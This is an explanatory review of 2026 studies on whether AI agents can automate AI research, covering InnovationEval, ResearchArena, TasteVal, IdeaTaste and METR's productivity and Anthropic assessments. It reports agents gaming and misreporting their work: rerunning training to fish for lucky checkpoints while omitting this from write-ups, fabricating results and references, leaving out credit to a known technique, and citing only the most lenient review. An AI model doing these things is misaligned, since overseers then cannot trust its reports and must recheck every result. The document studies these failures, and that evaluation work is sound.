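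Criticism did not help the agents much. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it noticed many of the faults the experts later found. It called the personality agent's traits "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats or claiming less. Africa noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. One of the outside services, more lenient than the rest, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

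The agents also failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of returning to the search, it changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals. The agent could have sought fresh ideas by starting subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it rarely did. The instructions may be partly to blame, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

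Both agents managed time and money badly. The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but when the first gave some encouraging results, the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents could check their remaining budgets at any time but finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from people, who work far more slowly.

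Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent could get one report from the strongest reviewing service, but only one did. The agents also acknowledged the rules on exploration time and later ignored them, probably because the scaffold loses details when it compresses the record of a long run. This looks like the easiest failure to repair, since a program can count pages, though it can't judge whether an agent chose its five traits well.

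### How much can two papers show?

Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often agents fail. Before the experiment, twelve coauthors estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%. At that rate, two attempts would both fail 49% of the time. Leading conferences also reject most papers written by people. The logs are better evidence than the rejections because much the same mistakes appeared in both main runs and in two earlier pilot runs.

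The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint an ordinary reviewer could not have made. Such a reviewer might have given a higher score, but would probably still have noticed the circular measure. The AI reviewers had no rival paper to defend and raised many of the same objections, though they were milder overall.

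The scaffold, OpenClaw, could also have held the agents back. A bug forced it to restart the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the other run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argued that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

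To test this, the researchers reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped while it still had time and money, the scaffold sent it a new review and made it continue. This agent clearly improved on the earlier ones by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were still too small to settle anything and it made no new contribution. It also ran short of money, which was the opposite of the earlier agents' problem. It spent most of the $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper.

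The rerun makes OpenClaw a less likely explanation for the outcome, but it also weakens the researchers' argument that a bigger budget would not have changed it. That argument rests partly on the agents having left so much unspent, which was true of Opus 4.8 but not of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers now spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, so $3,000 for a whole project is not lavish. The original authors also had months and far more computing power. But the agents had to answer only one question from each paper, and the experts objected mainly to the choice of experiments, which more money would not obviously have improved.

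Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for thinking that self-improving AI is unlikely to run away to superintelligence soon, and for doubting that progress on verifiable tasks will become explosive. People with those views helped choose the papers, adjust the scaffold and interpret the logs, a task that took over a hundred hours. They tried to limit the effect of their views by recruiting coauthors who disagreed with them, recording everyone's predictions in advance and publishing the reviews. They withheld the detailed TabPFN logs because Nguyen's paper was not yet public, so outsiders were less able to check that run. The coauthors still disagree about why the agents failed. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or failed to abandon an early conclusion.

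### Inventing a training method

A numerical score removes some of these doubts about the graders. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can match a recent human invention it has never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Post-training is the further training a language model receives after learning from a large body of text.

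Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one chip for 3,000 hours, to invent and implement a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. They had no internet access, and the SDPO paper appeared too late to be in their training data. The goal was much clearer than in either shadow evaluation because the agents knew which score to raise, but they still had to decide how to raise it and how to interpret each result.

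Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's technique would score 53.5, but a user could have spent the extra hours training with the existing method. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar amounts of training time, and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the scope of the task. This reduced the figure to 15% of SDPO's gain, or a score of 51.5 in this example. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

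The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already post-trained the smaller Luna model at OpenAI. Given a brief prompt, it chose the settings and chips and ran the post-training script, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Running a procedure that people have already worked out is valuable, but it is a different task from finding a better one.

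When their techniques did not work, both agents repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Scores vary by chance from run to run. If they typically vary by one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the technique does nothing. That advantage would disappear if someone trained a new model. The transcripts show that both agents knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

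Owen and Bye consider this probable reward hacking, although they can't tell how much was deliberate and how much was confusion. The write-ups also described techniques at length without making clear that the techniques did little or that others had invented them. Hardly any of this was literally false, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. The agents in the shadow evaluations had behaved better. One of them was the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which in the rerun reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. This may be partly because the shadow evaluations gave agents no single number to increase.

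The 15% is limited evidence of what AI agents can do in research. SDPO is one technique, and Epoch chose it after it had succeeded. Many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail, so the comparison sets a higher standard than the work of a typical research team. Also, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues did not test it. If the limits were active in Epoch's test, Anthropic's own staff might get better results from the same model.

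### Reading the paper or checking the work

If agents' write-ups can mislead, a reviewer who reads only the paper will overrate the work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) measured the size of this effect. In its ResearchArena study, three agents each produced 39 papers on 13 computer-science topics. The agents were given a topic and brief guidelines, and did everything else themselves for about $9 a paper.

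An automated reviewer first scored each paper on the ten-point scale of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code, logs and results, and two of the researchers checked each paper against those files.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
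| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |

On the first score, Claude Code did slightly better than the average human submission to ICLR, which got 5.42. This is only weak evidence of quality, because the automated reviewer could barely distinguish good papers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 human papers that had already been accepted or rejected. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers an average of 1.52 points above the rejected ones, but the automated reviewer put them only 0.25 points apart. The reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the same service whose lenient reviews had encouraged the agents in the shadow evaluations.

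Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons with methods it had never run, and Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed. Codex's papers were much more accurate, but they showed little because it often called its work a pilot study and stopped after a small experiment. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would get into a top conference. They also think the AI reviewers were too lenient even with full access to the files, partly because they gave credit for openly reporting negative results when a human reviewer would not.

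The system in *FARS* (2026) produced 166 papers. Experts wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of them and found occasional strong work, but here too they were stricter than an automated reviewer. A company that sorted such papers by automated score would have trouble finding the strong ones.

The models in ResearchArena are older than those in the other two experiments, so their rates of outright fabrication may no longer apply. InnovationEval suggests that the problem has become subtler. A reviewer can catch an invented number by checking it against the log, but has to suspect an omitted rerun before looking for it.

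### Would a better idea have helped?

Epoch could test this because newer models came out before it finished its report. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and remembered details of it, so they did not need to invent anything. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. It never mentioned the technique in its write-up, although it had searched the code it was given for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Epoch also gave the text of the paper to Fable 5. None of these attempts scored as well as the original.

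Fable 5.1's decision is the most instructive because the idea was known to be good. The experiments probably gave negative results because of a bug, unsuitable settings or too little training, but the agent treated them as evidence against the technique. Researchers constantly face the same choice about whether to abandon an idea. When the contract team's new data mix disappoints, the mix may be bad or the team may have tested it badly, and abandoning it is right only in the first case.

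The TabPFN agent made a different mistake. Its experiments led it to reject signals that Nguyen knew from experience don't work, but it then concluded that nothing else would work either.

These experiments fit poorly with the division that many of Field and colleagues' interviewees drew between having ideas and carrying them out. The agents' initial ideas were respectable and their code ran, but they were weak at designing a test that could settle the question, interpreting a disappointing result and coming up with new ideas after the first plan failed. These later ideas depend on what the project has found so far, which makes them harder to produce than an initial list of hypotheses.

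Kong and colleagues also found in their survey that AI-generated ideas often turn out worse once someone implements them. In ResearchArena, reviewers with access to the files rated papers on nine qualities, including novelty and clarity, and experimental rigour scored lowest for all three agents. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on more powerful chips, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

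Better models may fix this. Opus 4.8 did noticeably better work with extended reasoning than in the pilot runs without it, which produced papers too poor to send to the experts. Owen and Bye say recent models score far higher on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The closest evidence on newer models is Epoch's test on its own regular work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

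A whole research project requires so many skills that when a model fails, it is hard to tell which one was responsible. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) isolates how well models choose and interpret experiments by having the same coding agent run the experiments for every model.

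## Can AI choose good problems and experiments?

The contract team needed all three parts of research taste: choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results. A model could be good at one and poor at another, so a score for "taste" means little unless we know which part the test covers.

Each test also needs a standard for judging choices. If the problem is given, someone can run the proposed experiment and look at the result. Choices of problem are harder to judge because a company rarely learns what the problems it rejected would have led to. Test designers have used experts' preferences or later publications instead, but both are questionable standards.

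### Separating taste from coding

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn chose the problems in TasteVal, released in October 2026, so it does not test whether AI can choose good problems. They keep its eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published the instructions for another task that they did not use. That task gives the researcher about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages. The researcher has to pick 500 million of them to train a small language model that predicts clean text as well as possible in all nine languages. Every language counts equally, but the pool has over a hundred times as much Mandarin as Zulu, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter it.

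The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. A monitor checks that each description leaves no research decisions to the coding agent. In a sample exchange, the model first asked for equal shares of all nine languages with no filtering, as a baseline for measuring the effect of later choices. After each report, the model designs another experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. It sees its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from a hidden set.

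Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard, so the models were compared with something better than a typical expert's work. Each model made six attempts per task, and all six counted.

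The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach a score / model's chip time to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If the model finishes its 40 hours with a score the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Each attempt runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means that the model finishes in half the time on the same chip, not that a company could do the same research with half as many chips.

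Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and about every three months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

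### Faster progress to similar results

TasteVal also measures final scores regardless of time, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1. The models' scores on this scale doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no acceleration.

Diminishing returns could reconcile the two trends. Most research on a fixed problem makes quick gains at first and slower ones later. The table gives an invented example. In each row, the last column shows the multiplier of a model that needs all 40 hours to reach the expert's score.

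| Expert's chip time | Expert's score | Model's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 10 hours | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 20 hours | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 40 hours | 1.00 | 1 |

The multiplier doubles from each row to the next, but the required improvement in final score falls from 60% to 15% and then to 9%. If models' final scores rise at a steady rate, their multiplier will therefore double faster and faster as they approach the expert. The real results start at a similar multiplier. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

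Comparing models directly with the expert gives them no credit for exceeding the expert's final score, because their multiplier depends only on how soon they reach it. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converting the result into expert units.

Which trend is more useful depends on what limits research. A company with a long queue for chips would benefit from getting the same results in half the time. If progress requires results that experts do not reach, the final score is the better guide, and it is improving no faster than in 2023.

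### Is this taste or optimisation?

TasteVal's tasks have a fixed goal, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. A model could do well by trying sensible variations and keeping those that raise the score. A sceptic could argue that this is optimising a metric and doesn't require much taste.

An analysis by Jaffe and Sherburn partly supports the sceptic. They had a model sort 540 final solutions from 18 models according to whether each followed a known recipe, combined published methods, changed a published method or introduced something new. None introduced anything new, and neither did about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. But neither did the experts' solutions, of which 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed a published method. The tasks may not require invention, in which case they can't show whether a model is capable of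 it.

To find out how much the models depended on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the tasks. The models knew that a score existed but not how it worked, and they had no official data to check their solutions against. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see the score. Since both models lost roughly half, this small test doesn't suggest that hiding the score slows the trend. If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, models would recover a loss of that size in about three months, but other people would still be choosing the problems and defining the scores.

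The transcripts show that Fable 5.1 was weak at interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a run, so it had no good way to tell a small improvement from luck. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Fable 5 did repeat its runs, but it did so to benefit from lucky scores rather than to measure how much the scores varied. Fable 5.1 also bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

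A researcher who can predict a result accurately doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given each experiment's description and the results that came before it. The models have closed about half of the gap between a naive forecast, which assumes each score will equal the previous one, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030, which is slow compared with the rise of the compute multiplier.

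Jaffe and Sherburn list further reasons for caution. Their tasks use a single chip, while leading companies run far larger experiments in parallel, and no task requires coordination with other agents. Other limits may lead the study to underestimate the models. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to tune the scaffold, and they could have given the models a much larger budget. When they made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out no improvement. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote and ran its own code as when a separate coding agent did so.

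### The next step in a real investigation

Anthropic tested a similar skill on its own researchers' work. It selected 129 moments when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour, all from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Several Claude models read each session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

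Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the comparisons are not like-for-like because it chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time.

As a rough way to combine the two sets, suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20% when the researcher is about to make a strong choice. It would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of them came just before detours. Detours are presumably much rarer than that in most investigations, so a researcher who always followed the model's suggestion would probably do worse. A researcher who suspected a detour could still benefit from asking the model.

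The judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's step, which might also have led to one. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred the way Claude reasons. The rise from 51% to 64% is still reasonable evidence that the models improved at recognising a poor next step. The researcher had already chosen the problem in every case.

### Choosing between proposals

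A test of how well AI chooses problems has to let the problem vary. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question asked what research would help after a defence against prompt injection did well on benchmarks but failed against new attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

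Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs. When they worked alone, their preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and let each proposal appear in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

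The best model, Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. The other models' agreement rates were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, and with so few pairs, even Fable 5's rate was only just above the range consistent with guessing.

These figures measure whether a model could stand in for the ten researchers. They don't show whether it can recognise good research, because nobody carried out the projects. In recordings of the discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, which a conversation can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. A model that judged these matters better than the researchers could still score low.

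Part of Fable 5's shortfall seems to come from misunderstanding the task. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, according to the summary by Baig and colleagues. Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it chose correctly on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Researchers and models received the same scoring guide, with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models often focused on that anyway, and hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

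The human estimate also benefited from discussion, since two people worked on each label. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* disputed the conclusion that models trail researchers, and wondered whether letting models debate one another would make a difference. Fable 5 improved with more time to think, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but it was the only model to benefit consistently.

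*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses a firmer standard, because the right answers come from test results rather than opinion. It collects 11,488 pairs of ideas from papers on public leaderboards and asks models to predict which idea in each pair scored higher. But both ideas in a pair address the same goal, and people had already thought them worth trying, so the model only has to choose between methods for a given problem.

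### Predicting what researchers will do

Later publications show which problems researchers actually chose. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields, including code generation and machine-learning systems. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in those fields between January and August 2026.

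An AI judge compared each paper with the proposals closest to it and checked whether they shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan. Rare matches counted more than common ones. To set a human level, the researchers compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way. The agents reached 26% of the human level for citing the same literature and 18% for sharing ideas.

The table shows the share of 2026 papers on machine-learning systems that matched at least one other document. The two models each wrote 300 proposals on assigned topics.

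| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

This field had over 5,000 papers but only 300 proposals from each model, which gives the human row an advantage. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two models write as many proposals as there were papers. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the number of proposals explains only part of the gap.

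Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a field is working on but struggle to turn them into concrete approaches. One example concerns language models made of many "experts", only a few of which process any given word. A computer that can't hold all the experts in fast memory has to keep fetching them, which takes time. A 2026 paper retrained the model to reuse experts it had used recently. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and predicted which experts it would need, so that the computer could fetch them early. *IdeaTaste* counts this as the same problem with a different approach and gives the proposal less credit for the difference, although the comparison doesn't show which approach works better.

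The results give a stronger reason to doubt this standard, because a model that matches more human ideas does not necessarily propose better research. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. The reviewers rated DeepSeek V4 Flash's proposals almost as highly as the human papers, even though these proposals matched very few human ideas. Vague proposals may match more easily.

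Eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. They rated the AI proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the papers 71, but the gap for presentation was only 4 points. Proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success, so they did not seem to be good ideas that people had overlooked. But the reviewers thought 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers came from an AI, which may have affected their ratings. The papers also had the advantage of describing work that somebody had finished and considered worth publishing. Most of the models tested were small or cheap, and none was among the most capable of 2026, so a leading model might do much better.

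Citations are an unreliable measure of research taste. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it, asked models to predict how quickly papers would gain citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that the measure may be flawed. Papers can gain citations because the topic is fashionable or the authors are well known, and a good problem that nobody has worked on has no citations.

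### Better designs, weaker questions

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, a test in which 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, proposed studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who had supervised Hall's doctorate. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers without knowing who had written which. For each pair, they judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach people more about something important.

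GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although the states might differ in many other ways. Models released in 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which chance or a fixed rule determines whom a policy affects. Graders preferred almost all of these newer models' designs to Snyder's. But some of his papers were decades old, and the models had his work as a guide. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so a design may look convincing but depend on data nobody can get.

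Graders mostly found the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of questions, and Hall and Myers ask whether that quality is meaningful in a field like politics. They suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The grading was blind, so this explanation fits poorly unless the graders could guess the source, as the reviewers in *IdeaTaste* usually did. Had the graders chosen at random, the models would have won about half of the comparisons. The models usually won fewer, so the graders probably shared some preference, even if they disagreed about individual pairs.

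SnyderBench found that models' designs were strong but their questions were weak, while *IdeaTaste* found that models matched researchers' choice of problem more often than their choice of approach. Both findings could be right, because *IdeaTaste* gives no credit for a good approach that nobody has published, and it tested weaker models in different fields. Its low scores for approaches are poor evidence that the best current models choose bad ones, since those models do well when graders compare designs directly and when TasteVal runs their experiments. Nobody has tested their choice of problems in a comparable way, by carrying out projects chosen by models alongside projects chosen by people.

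## Do benchmark gains show up as faster research?

A company whose models can do a week of well-specified work, and can choose experiments for a set problem more efficiently than an expert, should be able to do research faster. Researchers testing whether this happens have measured four different things, and people often quote a figure for one as if it described another.

| Measure | In the contract project | Why the next measure may not rise |
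|---|---|---|
| Code produced | Agents write 5,000 lines where a person would have written 500 | The 500 lines would have done the same job just as soon |
| Time saved on a task | The sorting code takes an afternoon instead of two days | The researcher spends most of the week on other things |
| A researcher's total output | The researcher finishes three sound studies in the time one used to take | All three need a large training run, and the company has chips for one |
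| Rate at which models improve | The next model improves on the last by more than usual | |

In 2026, code output per engineer at Anthropic was more than 45 times its 2024 level, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That same year, respondents to a METR survey said AI made them about 3 times faster, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times. All of these figures could be right, because they measure different things.

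### Timing people with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI saved developers time. Experienced developers listed jobs they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each job to allow or forbid AI. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them faster.

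The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than current agents, so the slowdown finding is out of date. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed still matters, because many later figures rely on the same kind of self-estimate.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in a February update that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), or worked about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers both results unreliable.

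The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but a person would need 20 hours to finish.

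For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but 2 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It also thinks the bias is limited because only a minority of people and tasks seem to be missing, though the missing people include the heaviest users of AI. Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken, and some developers produced work of different quality with AI. METR could assign each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but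 even fewer people would agree to take part.

### Much more code

Anthropic gave the 45-fold figure, which covers daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter, in an October 2026 securities filing. It had earlier reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. The two figures have different baselines and may count code differently. If they are even roughly comparable, code output grew several-fold between spring and summer, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's research sped up that much.

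Changes in code review may be part of the explanation. Anthropic said in June that human code review had become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to read every line a colleague wrote can't read 45 times as many, so people presumably now read a much smaller share of the code before the company uses it. This lets the amount of merged code rise further, regardless of its quality.

Kwa (2026), one of the METR researchers behind the time-horizon study, estimated what the 8-fold figure implies for a researcher's total output. He accepts that 8 times the code does not mean 8 times the research. But he finds that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents more than double output in every standard economic model he tried.

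A simple model of this kind, with half the weight on code, is:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code grows 8-fold and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If only a quarter of the new code is as useful as the old, useful code doubles and output grows by a factor of about 1.4. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption about code quality, which is the hardest part to check. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

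### What the staff think

In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected this gap, which can arise because people do more of a task when it takes less effort.

Anthropic has published or informally collected several estimates from its employees of how many times more productive AI makes them. According to *wunan's shortform*, heavy users' median estimate in an earlier system card (the document a company publishes with a new model) was a doubling, and their mean was more than a tripling. wunan did not believe these figures and pointed to METR's 2025 trial. The company's figure for Mythos Preview was about 4. By October 2026, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls gave an average answer of about 12, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

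According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 4x productivity gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who each did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely for Mythos. An employee who votes for "12" in a poll may instead be thinking of the tasks that AI helps with most and overlooking time spent in meetings.

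METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a staff survey. It found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but said the report had not shown this. It also pointed out that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before full automation.

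### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the rate of model improvement directly in late 2026, and its study remains the best outside evidence about any leading company. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staffing figures, employee surveys and the company's own forecasts. They also held about fifteen interviews, but did not ask to use the unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free model use, mostly for analysing the data.

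METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not be surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate is that the score of Anthropic's best model has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

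| Analysis | Rate of improvement relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes partly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, recent models have improved less than their scores suggest, and the acceleration is smaller.

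METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

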